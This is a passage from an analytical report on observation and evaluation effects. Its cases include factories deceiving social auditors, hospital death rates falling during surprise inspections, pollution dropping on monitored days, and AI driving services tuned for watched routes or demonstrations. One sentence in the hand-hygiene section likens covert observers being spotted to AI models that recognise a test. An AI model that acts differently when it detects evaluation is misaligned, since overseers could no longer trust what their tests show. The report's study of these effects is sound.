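Other failures came so soon after approval that the evaluators had more likely missed existing problems than approved a safe site that later got worse. In May 2009 OSHA announced Star status for an American Packaging plant in Wisconsin. Five months later an explosion killed a worker there, and inspectors found 29 serious violations. At Indspec, a chemical plant in Pennsylvania, a regional administrator praised an "excellent" safety system in September 2008, a month before a release of fuming sulphuric acid forced a nearby town to evacuate. The Labor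 Department said that the evaluation had been thorough and that a process the plant rarely ran had caused the release. If so, evaluators visiting for a few days would probably not have seen that process in operation.

Critics can overstate how much scrutiny members escape. The trade union federation AFL-CIO estimated that OSHA would need 129 years to visit every American workplace once, so inspectors hardly ever visit the typical site outside the programme. A member that a team of evaluators visits every few years gets more attention. The exemption matters most in dangerous industries, where OSHA runs targeted inspection campaigns that skip members. No one has measured how often safety standards slip after approval. Jason Smith, a union representative at a ConocoPhillips refinery in Oklahoma, told the Center for Public Integrity that relations went back to being "combative" once the company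 had its flag, but that is one worker's account.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Labor Department announced that it would expand OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) so that more firms could evaluate themselves and "avoid routine inspections", the trade magazine Safety+Health reported. The federal part of the programme had shrunk to 1,410 sites by September 2016. OSHA had acknowledged, in a press release quoted in Safety+Health's *OSHA seeks comment on ways to modernize and improve VPP*, that the programme had stretched the agency's resources and made it harder to ensure the quality of applicants' safety systems.

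OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), which took effect on 16 June 2026, requires members' safety systems to have seven elements instead of four. They include coordination with contractors and staffing agencies, the area where the Inspector General had found OSHA's information weakest. The participants' association supports the change, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs* (2026).

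OSHA may also re-approve some Star sites through a compressed evaluation, which covers every element but concentrates on changes since the last approval and on the site's latest self-evaluation. OSHA had earlier tried reviewing only one or two elements, but stopped because the elements depended on one another. The compressed evaluation avoids that problem, but evaluators rely more on what the site has reported about itself.

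The manual also creates an Elite distinction for members that have held Star status for at least 15 consecutive years and meet other criteria. At the intervals OSHA used in 2012, a site could reach 15 years with an initial evaluation and three return visits.

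## Supplier factories kept for the auditors

When a clothing brand sends auditors to a supplier abroad, the factory they visit may not be the one that makes its clothes, a problem OSHA's evaluators did not have. In many other cases it is the right factory, but managers have sent some workers home and told the rest what to say. Some factory managers intend to mislead auditors, whereas nobody meant to mislead the analysts who relied on Opower's first ten sites. A reviewer who expects deception needs different checks.

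### Who orders an audit and what it covers

As clothing companies moved production to independent factories in countries with weak labour inspection, they came under public pressure over conditions there. They responded with codes of conduct for suppliers and with social audits, which are private inspections that check working conditions against such a code. Human Rights Watch explains that, in theory, these audits supplement government inspections.

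A brand may audit a supplier with its own staff, hire an auditing firm, or require the supplier to obtain a certificate. To get a certificate, the supplier arranges the audit and may pay for it. In *Hidden Harm* (2021), Transparentem, a non-profit group that investigates supply chains, points out that a supplier that fails an audit can lose its customers, and that an auditor working for the factory has a reason to be lenient if the factory might hire them again. Workers' organisations usually can't see the audit reports, though they could spot errors in them.

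*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyses 16,795 audits from the database of one of the world's largest social auditing firms. The audits covered 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009, and were mostly of factories making garments, accessories, electronics and toys. The brands nearly always decided which suppliers to audit and whether the brand or the supplier would pay. The auditors answered yes-or-no questions about child labour, forced labour, working hours, minimum wages, discipline, the treatment of foreign workers, and health and safety. One question was whether any aisle or exit was blocked or locked. Factories had several weeks' notice of announced audits.

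### Show factories, false books and missing workers

Alexandra Harney, a former *Financial Times* correspondent in southern China, described the most thorough form of deception in her book *The China Price* (2008). A supplier keeps a model factory that meets its foreign customers' codes and shows it to their auditors. The supplier sends some of the work to another factory that the customers don't know about, where people work longer hours.

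An audit of the model factory may be accurate in every detail but cover only part of an order. If the supplier sews 30,000 of an order's 100,000 shirts there and the rest elsewhere, the audit covers 30 per cent of the order, while the brand believes that it covers everything. Unlike the chemicals distributor's inspector, who knew that there were forty-seven other depots, the brand doesn't know that it lacks a full list of sites.

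This arrangement also requires false records, because the model factory's books have to show that its own workers made the whole order within legal hours. *Chinese factories accused of faking records* (*Financial Times*, 2005) reported that managers were getting better at falsifying time cards and payrolls to disguise underpayment and excessive hours. Consultants in China and India also sell help with passing audits. According to research by journalists and academics collected by Transparentem, some have produced paperwork for whole teams of nonexistent workers, or taken auditors to a "show factory" instead of the one they had come to inspect.

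Transparentem's own evidence is of simpler deception at the real sites. Its investigators heard about efforts to deceive auditors at most of the nearly 20 garment factories and spinning mills they investigated in India, Malaysia and Myanmar. At almost every site in India and Myanmar, workers said that managers hid young employees during audits or told them to stay away. The young workers hid in dormitories, bathrooms, a pump room and a cellar, and in India they waited there for ten minutes to eight hours. At one Indian mill, several people said that managers locked the under-18s in a room until the auditors left.

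Some factories also changed working conditions for audits. A worker in Myanmar said she had to wear a mask against down feathers only when auditors were due, and another said her factory stocked soap and medicine only for audits. These are resource and observation effects, though managers had arranged them.

Workers sometimes cooperated because they feared losing their jobs. "If the factory fails the audit, they won't get orders," one worker in Myanmar said. A few said managers paid people 10,000 to 30,000 kyat for answering well, two to six times the daily minimum wage.

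Three manufacturing groups in India and one factory each in Malaysia and Myanmar denied deceiving auditors. Transparentem did not choose its sites at random or ask every worker about audits, so its findings cannot establish how common such deception is across the industry.

### Ali Enterprises

Ali Enterprises made clothes in Karachi, mainly for the German discount retailer KiK. On 11 September 2012, a fire there killed more than 250 people. Twenty-two days earlier, the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Social Accountability International, the New York non-profit that owns the standard, gave the dates in its *Q & A* (2012).

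A press report summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* says two inspectors visited the factory and approved it in nine areas, including health and safety. The Clean Clothes Campaign, an alliance of labour groups, disputes that the visit took place. Its *Complaint filed against Italian auditor for ignoring fatal flaws in garment factory* alleges that RINA left the audit to a local subcontractor and that nobody from either company entered the building. The audit report nevertheless described several safe emergency routes and enough firefighting equipment.

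After the fire, federal investigators found that the building had no fire alarms and that the two exits on the second floor were permanently locked. An illegal wooden mezzanine had burned quickly and blocked the stairs, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*. Bars covered the windows. Thousands of people worked at the factory, but only 268 appeared on the social security register. An auditor could have found this mismatch without entering the building. Aleem Ahmed, a survivor who had worked there for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came.

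Social Accountability International also looked into the audit. Its report, as summarised in the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286*, found that the auditors had not noticed that documents were false and that the factory had denied them access to parts of the plant. The denied access is more damaging for the certifier, because auditors may miss a good forgery, but they know when they have been refused entry and can withhold the certificate.

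RINA (2018) defended its work in a press statement, saying that it had audited the factory in two stages and that the factory had met the standard at the time. It argued that photographs taken after the fire showed conditions substantially different from those its audit had recorded about two months earlier. The company said it could not release the audit report for legal reasons.

That defence could account for some of what investigators found. Locking a door or taking down an extinguisher takes minutes, and Ahmed's recollection suggests that the equipment was not always in place. An extra floor is harder to explain. Unless the owners built it in the two months before the fire, the auditors missed it, never went there or left it out of their report. If RINA is right, its certificate was out of date within three weeks of being issued, and customers had no way of knowing.

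The owners also relied on the certificate, which their lawyer said proved they had been running a model business, as Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) reported in *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned*. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, and the campaigners objected to the verdict in the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures*. Locked exits and barred windows help explain why the arson killed so many people. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths in London, simulated the fire and concluded that hundreds could have lived if someone had identified the safety failures and acted on them, the trade publication Just Style reported.

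RINA has not had to accept responsibility. A criminal complaint in Italy in 2014 led to no finding of liability, according to industriAll Europe, a trade union federation. In 2018 victims' relatives, unions and campaign groups complained to Italy's National Contact Point, the office that handles cases under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. They signed a mediated settlement the next year, but RINA refused to. The office closed the case in 2020, recommending that RINA make a humanitarian gesture without admitting liability and recording that RINA would not agree to publication of the conciliator's report (Italy National Contact Point, 2020). In 2021 RINA said it was arranging scholarships for Pakistani schoolchildren, but again rejected liability and declined to apologise.

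### How often the records are false

Sarosh Kuruvilla, a professor of industrial relations at Cornell University, has the largest body of evidence on how often auditors work from bad records. His team summarised its findings from confidential company data in The Conversation article *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*. About 45 per cent of 40,458 factory audits relied on falsified or unreliable information, and in China and India the share was more than half. The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones, as one would expect if managers were hiding violations.

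China and India supplied 31,652 of the audits, or 78 per cent, so the overall figure mostly reflects those two countries. If at least half of their audits were unreliable, the share across the other countries was at most about 27 per cent. The Toronto Star's *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers' plight 'worse than ever'* gives the overall share as 41 per cent and says the data came from a single auditing company and covered 2011 to 2017. Either figure could be too low, because undetected forgeries would count as reliable. Either also overstates deliberate fraud to the extent that some unreliable records were just careless.

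Transparentem also cites two smaller data sets with similar rates. The Fair Labor Association, a monitoring organisation, said that 40 per cent of the suppliers it audited in 2010 had presented fake wage records. In a 2018 survey of 203 auditors in 16 countries, 40 per cent said they had met workers who seemed to be giving coached answers.

### What the auditors themselves contribute

Even at an honest factory, the result depends partly on who does the audit. Short and colleagues tested this by comparing different teams' audits of the same factory, adjusting for the year, team size and other factors. The auditing firm assigned people mainly by language and availability, so teams with more training, for example, were unlikely to be sent to systematically worse factories. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

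| Difference between audits | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The supplier or its agent paid, not the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| The best-trained team member had taken one more course | 0.14 more |
| The team was all women, not all men | 0.35 more |
| The team was mixed, not all men | almost 0.5 more |
| The audit was unannounced | 0.2 more (not statistically significant) |

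Teams with longer service also recorded more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before. Most of these effects are small. Seven more training courses would add about one violation, and the change in payer is associated with a difference of 8 per cent. The payment finding is a correlation, and a randomised trial in India that changed who paid pollution auditors gives stronger evidence. None of these findings measure how much the factories hid from every team.

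Recorded violations fell with each visit. The second audit of a factory found 0.9 fewer than the first, and the fourth found 2.8 fewer. Factories may have fixed the problems or learned what to hide, and the count would fall either way.

A later study followed one global clothing brand that used both its own employees and outside firms to audit factories. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter written jointly with Short and Toffel, found that the brand's own auditors recorded more violations. Critics of corporate auditing usually prefer outside firms because they are more independent. Outside firms did better in markets where the brand also audited some factories itself, and when a different firm had done the previous audit. One explanation, which would apply only to brands that want to know the truth,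 is that a brand can supervise its own staff more closely, whereas an outside firm can cut corners unnoticed.

### How outsiders uncovered the deception

Transparentem's investigators relied mainly on interviews away from the factory. They spoke to workers in their own languages, usually one at a time, without telling the employer. Workers described the coaching, which interviews inside the factory were unlikely to reveal. One worker in Myanmar said that staff stood and listened while she and her colleagues talked to auditors.

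How long auditors spend at a site matters, as well as which site they visit. After one Transparentem investigation, several companies audited the same factory, which had between 1,500 and 2,000 workers. One company's team interviewed 135 people in four hours and found no major problem that needed fixing at once. Even ten interviewers working separately would have had less than 18 minutes per person, unless they spoke to people in groups. A consultancy working for the other companies interviewed 210 workers over two and a half days and found several major problems. Its individual interviews averaged 30 minutes.

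The investigators also checked workers' accounts against documents from outside the factory. In India, birth dates in the state insurance records of several factories were one to six years earlier than those on the workers' school certificates or genuine identity cards.

Off-site interviews have limits. When buyers commissioned follow-up audits in Myanmar, the auditors found nobody under 18 at any of the factories. Managers may have hidden the young workers again, or dismissed them after Transparentem raised the matter. One company admitted that part of a factory had "probably" employed casual workers as young as 15 before its audit. Interviewers also have to find the workers, which is difficult when a brand has never heard of the factory where they work.

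A comparison of output with capacity can reveal that such a factory exists. The reviewer estimates how much the declared workforce could have made:

maximum output = workers × hours worked × 60 × efficiency ÷ minutes of work per item

Suppose a factory declares 200 sewing-machine operators on 48-hour weeks, a shirt takes 20 minutes to sew at full speed, and the operators reach 60 per cent of that speed. In four weeks they could sew about 69,000 shirts. If the factory shipped 110,000, either its operators worked about 76 hours a week, contrary to their time cards, or someone else sewed some 41,000 shirts. (These figures are invented.) The reviewer can then ask the managers to explain the difference and request delivery notes showing where the fabric went.

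The calculation needs the factory's total output, and a brand normally knows only its own orders. If the brand in this example had bought 40,000 of the shirts, nothing would have looked wrong. Brands that share a supplier would have to pool their order figures or obtain shipping records. The efficiency estimate also has to be accurate, because at 95 per cent efficiency the same 200 people could have made almost all the shirts in normal hours.

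Unannounced visits counter preparation that takes time, such as coaching workers or borrowing safety equipment. Transparentem recommends them, especially at night and at weekends. A young worker in Myanmar said her manager had put her on night shifts because the auditors came by day, so a surprise daytime visit would have missed her too. This may partly explain why unannounced audits made so little difference in the data that Short and colleagues studied. Surprise visits also do little to expose books that a factory falsifies all year, and nothing to expose a second factory at an address the auditor doesn't have.

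### Whether audits have improved

Nobody appears to have repeated Kuruvilla's measurement on audits since 2017, so no trend is known. The more recent evidence consists mostly of individual failures and critics' judgements. Re:Structure Lab's *Social Auditing and Ethical Certification* (2022) reviewed the evidence and found persistent problems in detecting forced labour. Transparentem still says on its *Audit Deception* pages that audit deception regularly arises in its projects. In an earlier case, 28 social audits in two years at Top Glove, a Malaysian maker of rubber gloves, failed to settle whether migrant workers had access to their own passports. Workers told the *Guardian* in 2018 that they received keys to the passport lockers only temporarily, for the auditors' benefit. The company denied withholding passports.

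Coca (2022) reported in *Crisis of Confidence* that political conditions in China have made reliable audits harder to carry out. Volkswagen commissioned an audit of its joint-venture factory in Xinjiang, a region where foreign governments and researchers have accused China of using forced labour. The Jamestown Foundation's *An Assessment of the Audit of Volkswagen's Controversial Factory in Xinjiang* concluded from a leaked copy that Volkswagen had wrongly suggested both that the audit applied the SA8000 standard and that the auditing firm had experience of social audits.

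Remote audits may have made the problem worse. In a separate chapter on audits of management systems, Palmarozzo found that remote auditors recorded fewer violations than those who went in person, possibly because they had more trouble obtaining evidence. The gap was smaller for teams with more experience of on-site visits.

Demand for audits is growing. *Checking Boxes Cheating Workers* (2025), by Partners for Dignity & Rights, an American group critical of the industry, warns that social audits may become a standard way to comply with new laws requiring companies to check their supply chains, including a European Union directive.

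Some rules have become stricter. RINA said that the body overseeing SA8000 certifiers significantly revised the standard after the Karachi fire, particularly on fire safety. The report form for the 2026 edition, Social Accountability International's *Interim Minimum Audit Report* (2026), has a log in which auditors list each photograph, where they took it and which finding it supports. Dated photographs of the exits at Ali Enterprises would have helped to settle whether conditions changed between the audit and the fire, but they would not have shown the parts of the plant that the auditors could not enter.

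## Hospitals and air monitors on the days when someone is watching

Managers may choose which factory a reviewer visits, borrow equipment for the day and coach the workers, and any of these could improve the result. To measure the effect of observation alone, a researcher needs results from the same place with and without an observer, taken from records that continue after the observer leaves. Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, has such records on hospital patients, and NASA has them on air quality.

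### Surprise inspections of American hospitals

The Joint Commission, an independent non-profit, accredits American hospitals. Every 18 to 36 months its inspectors arrive without warning and spend about a week watching how staff wash their hands, manage medicines and write notes. Hospitals rarely fail, but a failure can stop payments from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes. The two often supply at least half of a hospital's revenue, as Rapaport (2017) reported in *Hospitals Have Lower Death Rates During Surprise Inspections*.

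*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared deaths within 30 days of admission among Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. It covered 244,787 admissions during inspection weeks and 1,462,339 in the three weeks before and the three weeks after.

| Deaths within 30 days | Other weeks | Inspection week | Difference after adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
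|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.21% | 7.03% | −0.12 points (−0.22 to −0.01) |
| Major teaching hospitals | 6.41% | 5.93% | −0.38 points (−0.74 to −0.03) |

The adjustment allows for patients' social and clinical characteristics. Because the same hospitals appear in both columns, a selection effect cannot explain the gap.

The gap is too small for a hospital or its inspectors to notice without pooling data from many visits. The average hospital admitted about 123 Medicare patients in its inspection week. At the usual death rate, about nine of them would die within 30 days, and the adjusted difference is one fewer death for every seven inspections. Still, Jena told Rapaport that hospitals could avoid nearly 3,600 deaths a year if they always worked as they do in inspection weeks. Healthcare Dive links that estimate to large teaching hospitals, which had about 900,000 Medicare admissions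 a year. Given the confidence interval for those hospitals, the true figure could be from about 270 to 6,700.

To test whether chance could have produced the result, Barnett and colleagues shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times and repeated the comparison each time. The real difference was larger than 99.5 per cent of the shuffled ones. They also checked whether hospitals had treated fewer or easier patients during inspections, but the number of admissions, the reasons for them, the procedures and the length of stay were all much the same.

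Vineet Arora, a researcher at the University of Chicago who was not involved in the study, pointed out to Rapaport that patients could still have differed in ways the records missed. The adjustment gives some reason to take this seriously, since it cut the overall gap from 0.18 points to 0.12. If inspection-week patients were slightly healthier on the measures in Medicare's data, they may also have been slightly healthier in other ways. But patients did not know when inspectors would come, so healthier ones had no obvious reason to choose those weeks. The evidence that teaching hospitals reacted more strongly is weaker than it looks in the table, because their confidence interval includes the 0.12 points found for all hospitals.

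### What staff might have done differently

Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in infections with *Clostridium difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals. This does not fit the obvious explanation that staff were more careful about whatever the inspectors were checking, because better hand-washing should have reduced infections. Deaths after cardiac arrest in hospital and two broader measures of patient safety did not change significantly either, although Miller, in *Under Scrutiny*, an article from Harvard Medical School, mentions a small reduction in preventable complications after surgery.

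Several explanations remain. Barnett and colleagues suggested that closer attention to paperwork might improve communication between staff, according to HealthExec's *Mortality improves during surprise Joint Commission inspections*. Jena thought that doctors and nurses might make diagnoses and treatment decisions differently, and Arora suggested that they might check prescriptions more carefully before patients went home. Medicare's records cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations, because they show who entered hospital, what procedures they had and whether they died, but not how long a doctor spent reading a chart. Researchers who went onto the wards to find out would also be observers, so their presence could change how staff behaved.

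The records also don't show how much of the fall in deaths came from observation and how much from extra resources. A hospital that learns on Monday morning that inspectors have arrived can call in senior staff for the rest of the week, and Miller reports that the larger drop at teaching hospitals may reflect their greater resources and staffing. The fall is therefore best read as the combined effect of being watched and of anything the hospital could arrange at short notice.

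Barnett and colleagues measured deaths, whereas inspectors judge whether staff follow procedures, so the study cannot show how much an inspection raises a hospital's score. Hand-washing, for example, may improve far more than the death rate does during an inspection, and several studies of hand-washing have found this.

### Air monitors that run one day in six

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particulate matter, or fine airborne particles, in outdoor air, and decides county by county whether the air meets its standards. Factories in a county that fails face tougher permits and more inspections, and a county that keeps failing can lose federal highway money.

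Most monitors in the 2000s measured the particles by drawing air through a filter, which a technician collected and sent to a laboratory. The EPA estimated in 1993 that this cost about $41,000 a year per site if done daily and $21,000 if done one day in six. It therefore allowed many sites to run one day in six, and it published each year's dates in advance, so anyone could look up when a monitor would be off.

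Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared the two kinds of day using a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning. The satellite measures how much sunlight the particles in the air block, in squares of ten kilometres by ten, whether or not the monitor below is running. The sample covers 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. The main calculation was

log of particle level = β × (1 if the monitor is off that day, 0 if it is on) + controls

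where β is approximately the proportional difference between unmonitored and monitored days, and the controls include the weather, the site, the season and the day of the week. A six-day cycle falls on each weekday in turn, so the weekly rhythm of traffic and work cannot produce a gap. Zou found that particle levels were 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days, about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Levels were flat across the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the sixth.

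Few other things in nature or business run on a six-day cycle, but Zou also looked for gaps where nobody had a reason to create one.

| Where Zou looked | Extra pollution on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| Sites monitored one day in six | 1.6% |
| Sites monitored one day in three | 0.3% (not statistically significant) |
| Sites monitored every day, using the one-in-six calendar | None detected |
| Sites on the one-in-six calendar for pollutants with no legal limit | None detected |
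| 490 one-in-six sites, before the monitor closed | 2.1% |
| The same 490 sites, after it closed | None detected |

After a monitor shut, pollution rose on the days it would have been running and stayed about the same on other days. Polluters had apparently been cutting back on monitored days without polluting more later to make up for it, so pollution on unmonitored days was at its usual level.

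### Where the gap was largest

The gap was widest when a county was most at risk of breaching the annual limit for fine particles, which was then 15 micrograms per cubic metre. It was more than 7 per cent after a month above that level, and there was no gap when recent levels had been far below it.

Such a gap could hide a breach. Suppose a county's monitor averages 14.5 micrograms, comfortably legal, while the other five days are 7 per cent worse, at about 15.5. The true average is then about 15.3, which is over the limit. (This assumes that particles at ground level vary by the same percentage as those the satellite detects, and that the gap persists for the whole period.)

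Counties with the widest gaps tended to have dirtier air, a history of failing the standard, and more employment in mining or wood products. Wood-product plants ran at about 60 per cent of capacity, the lowest rate of any polluting manufacturer in the study, so they had spare capacity to move work between days. Coal-fired power stations pollute more, but many run around the clock, and a one-day cut would be costly.

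Factories are unlikely to have organised this alone, because they rarely see last month's readings and one plant's cutback would do little in a county with many. Local governments see the readings and face the penalties. Zou examined 6,232 "Action Days", on which local agencies warn the public of bad air and ask people to drive less and save energy. Agencies were about 10 per cent more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day, which suggests that the schedule influenced roughly 100 of the warnings. Those warnings probably made the air cleaner, but they were timed to fit the monitoring schedule rather than to protect public health.

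The evidence about who was responsible is circumstantial, because Zou had no records of agreements between officials and factories, and the industrial patterns are correlations. The satellite measures the whole column of air below it, at one moment in the morning, and cannot measure through cloud. Wind also carries particles across county lines, which may be why some counties seemed to have cleaner air on unmonitored days. None of this readily explains a drop that recurs every sixth day and vanishes when the monitor closes, so the case for an observation effect is stronger here than in the hospitals.

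### What an unannounced start removes

The air-monitoring dates were public, but keeping them secret may not have solved the problem. The Joint Commission keeps its hospital inspection dates secret, yet the death rate fell as inspection weeks began and returned to its earlier level when they ended, according to the US patient-safety agency's summary of Barnett and colleagues. Surprise inspections stop a hospital from rehearsing for a month beforehand, but staff still know when inspectors are on the ward.

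Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, randomly assigned 23 Danish public hospitals to announced or surprise inspections. They told every hospital to expect inspectors two days before a scheduled meeting with management, but visited 12 of them about three months early. Inspectors rated compliance with 113 indicators. Hospitals caught by surprise met the standards 0.6 percentage points less often, a difference well within the range of chance. The confidence interval ruled out a shortfall of more than about 2.5 points, and Ehlers and colleagues had expected one of 5 points.

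The result doesn't prove that advance notice is harmless. The hospitals knew that nobody would publish the findings or use them for accreditation, so those expecting a visit had little reason to prepare. Compliance was also around 96 per cent in both groups, which left little room for improvement. An Australian pilot study cited by Ehlers and colleagues indicated that more organisations would fail if inspectors gave short notice. Inspectors were also visible in both groups of the Danish trial, so it couldn't measure any effect of simply having an inspector in the room.

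*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* compares 3,047 matched pairs of observations at a teaching hospital, one by a known observer and one by a covert observer, usually a medical student. Staff cleaned their hands on 78 per cent of the required occasions when they knew someone was watching and 55 per cent when they didn't. The gap was 30 points for nurses and 11 for physicians. The overall gap is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 2.9, compared with the 1.21 that McCambridge and colleagues found when they pooled studies of many kinds of behaviour. Like hand washing, opening every drum when an inspector is near is a quick task that is easy to do properly on demand, so an observation effect of ten points at the depots is more plausible than the pooled figure suggests.

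However, covert observers are soon recognised. In interviews for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, staff who ran hand-hygiene audits described nurses warning colleagues as soon as the auditors walked in. Students brought in from outside went unrecognised for about a month. AI models that recognise a test pose a similar problem.

### Measuring the effect with a second source

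Zou, and Barnett and colleagues, avoided this problem by using data that people at the sites were not trying to improve. The same approach can work on a single ward. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) describes a German intensive care unit where hand-sanitiser dispensers logged every press over Wi-Fi. The dispensers had been there for months, so staff were used to them. A student then openly observed staff in ten 2.5-hour sessions and found that they followed the hand-cleaning rules 70 per cent of the time.

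The dispensers logged 3.9 uses per patient per hour during those sessions and 2.6 at the same times on days without an observer. Use returned to normal as soon as the student left. If staff needed to clean their hands equally often on both kinds of day, the correction is

ordinary adherence = observed adherence × (uses when unobserved ÷ uses when observed)

Rahe and colleagues calculated that the observed figure had to be reduced by about 24 per cent, which put ordinary adherence at 53 per cent. The averages they give imply a reduction of a third, which would put it at about 47 per cent. Either way, the observed figure was at least 17 points too high. It would have been higher still with a different observer, since a well-known hygiene specialist had recorded 80 to 85 per cent on the same unit over the years.

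A reviewer should check that the second source agrees with a human observer when both record at once. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes such a check by researchers in São Paulo. In the later phase of the study, human observers recorded 65 per cent compliance and an electronic system recorded 71 per cent at the same time. With no observer in the room, the system recorded 40 per cent. That drop of about 30 points is much larger than the 6-point difference between the two methods, so most of it probably reflects a change in behaviour.

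Continuous data can also be unreliable if the people under review control the equipment. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether local governments skip monitoring when they expect bad air. One monitor in Jersey City collected 33 per cent fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. The EPA's Acid Rain Program discourages such gaps by filling them with the highest recent reading, so a power station that loses data looks dirtier than it probably was, as Zou explained on the podcast Resources Radio. Outsourcing the equipment does not fully solve the problem either. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* found that air pollution in Chinese cities dropped around the time that a city signed other contracts with the company that ran its monitors, as might happen if the company wanted to please the city.

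Zou recommends more continuous monitoring, and the shift is under way. Between 2001 and 2013, the number of sites monitored every day rose from 250 to 489, while the number monitored every sixth day fell from 776 to 406. The satellite worked as a check because nobody was penalized for its 10:30 a.m. readings. If the EPA began to fine counties based on those readings, some might reduce pollution only until the satellite had passed.

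## AI services launched under extra supervision: driverless cars and automated prescriptions

Companies often launch an AI service with people on hand to correct it. An employee rides in a driverless taxi and can stop it, or a doctor checks each prescription that a program writes. A supervised result comes from the software and those people working together, while an unsupervised result shows what happens when nobody steps in before the software's decision takes effect. The difference is a resource effect, as with the extra checker at the depots. Launch results usually describe an arrangement that the company plans to end, because a service that needs a person for every ride or prescription saves little labour.

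### Extra attention to famous drivers' routes

Staff can also improve results before a ride begins. Tesla sells driver-assistance software called Full Self-Driving, which steers and brakes while the driver stays ready to take over. In July 2024 Business Insider reported that Tesla had optimised the software for roads used by its chief executive, Elon Musk, and by influencers who film their drives. Electrek's *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self-Driving routes for himself, influencers* (2024) recounts that the reporters spoke to more than a dozen current and former employees, all but one anonymously. The employees said that staff scrutinised images and clips from Musk's cars and gave "VIP" treatment to data from prominent drivers, such as YouTubers, when looking for faults to fix.

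This could make a difference because of how such software learns. Cars send video clips to the company, where staff label features such as lane lines, traffic lights and kerbs, and engineers train the software on the labelled clips. If many of the clips come from one confusing junction, the software will probably make fewer mistakes there, and perhaps at similar junctions elsewhere. Every customer has the same software, so checking the version number would not reveal that it drives better on some roads than on others. Neither would an unannounced ride along Musk's commute.

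A journalist would learn little from a single ride in any case. Suppose, using invented figures, that drivers have to take over once every 1,000 miles on ordinary roads and once every 5,000 miles on the favoured ones. A 50-mile ride would have no takeover 95 per cent of the time on ordinary roads and 99 per cent of the time on favoured roads. The difference becomes clear only over many rides. If influencers posted 20,000 miles of driving from the favoured roads, viewers would see about four takeovers, compared with about 20 over the same distance on ordinary roads.

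The employees described where staff focused, which is weaker evidence than measurements of how the cars drove. Electrek concludes only that the software "may" handle the favoured routes better. Tesla could also have had a good reason to look closely at clips from influencers, who film the software's mistakes and describe them in detail. An outside reviewer could test for an effect by comparing takeover rates on influencers' usual routes with rates on randomly chosen routes in the same cities.

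### Uber's demonstration ride

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

Press accounts link how Uber set up its cars to the company's wish to impress its own leaders. Days after the crash, the *New York Times* reported that chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi had planned to visit Arizona in April and that local managers wanted to give him a ride without glitches. Later that year, a Business Insider investigation reported that engineers had turned off the car's ability to brake hard in an emergency and tinkered with its ability to swerve. According to Slashdot's *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The Company Deserves Some Fault*, the investigation found that engineers had been under pressure to tune the car for a smoother ride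 before a big year-end demonstration, so it would not respond to everything it detected.

Uber's leaders played the story down at a staff meeting. Eric Meyhofer, who ran the self-driving unit, suggested that the reporters had gone to former employees and outsiders for "sensational bits". Business Insider replied that it had spoken to half a dozen people, all of whom worked for Uber on the day of the crash.

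The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, found in its 2019 final report that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. When the software recognised the emergency, a deliberate one-second delay held back its response. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while the car was driving itself. The NTSB did not attribute these settings to a demonstration. It concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of operators and its safety culture. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one.

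Uber had good reason to want fewer sudden stops. 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a post on a blog about self-driving cars, points out that frequent hard braking is dangerous because other drivers follow too closely. The same blog's *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* explains that waiting a second gives the software more data to help it tell a person from a bag, a bird or a cloud of exhaust.

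On a demonstration ride, however, Khosrowshahi would have felt every needless stop but would have noticed a suppressed response only if something had been in the road. If a car brakes needlessly every ten miles and meets a real emergency every 10,000 miles (again invented figures), about one ten-mile ride in a thousand will include an emergency. On almost all the others, turning down the braking makes the car seem better. A reviewer can check for this by asking which settings changed before the ride, then testing the same car with staged hazards on a track.

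### Robotaxis with an employee on board

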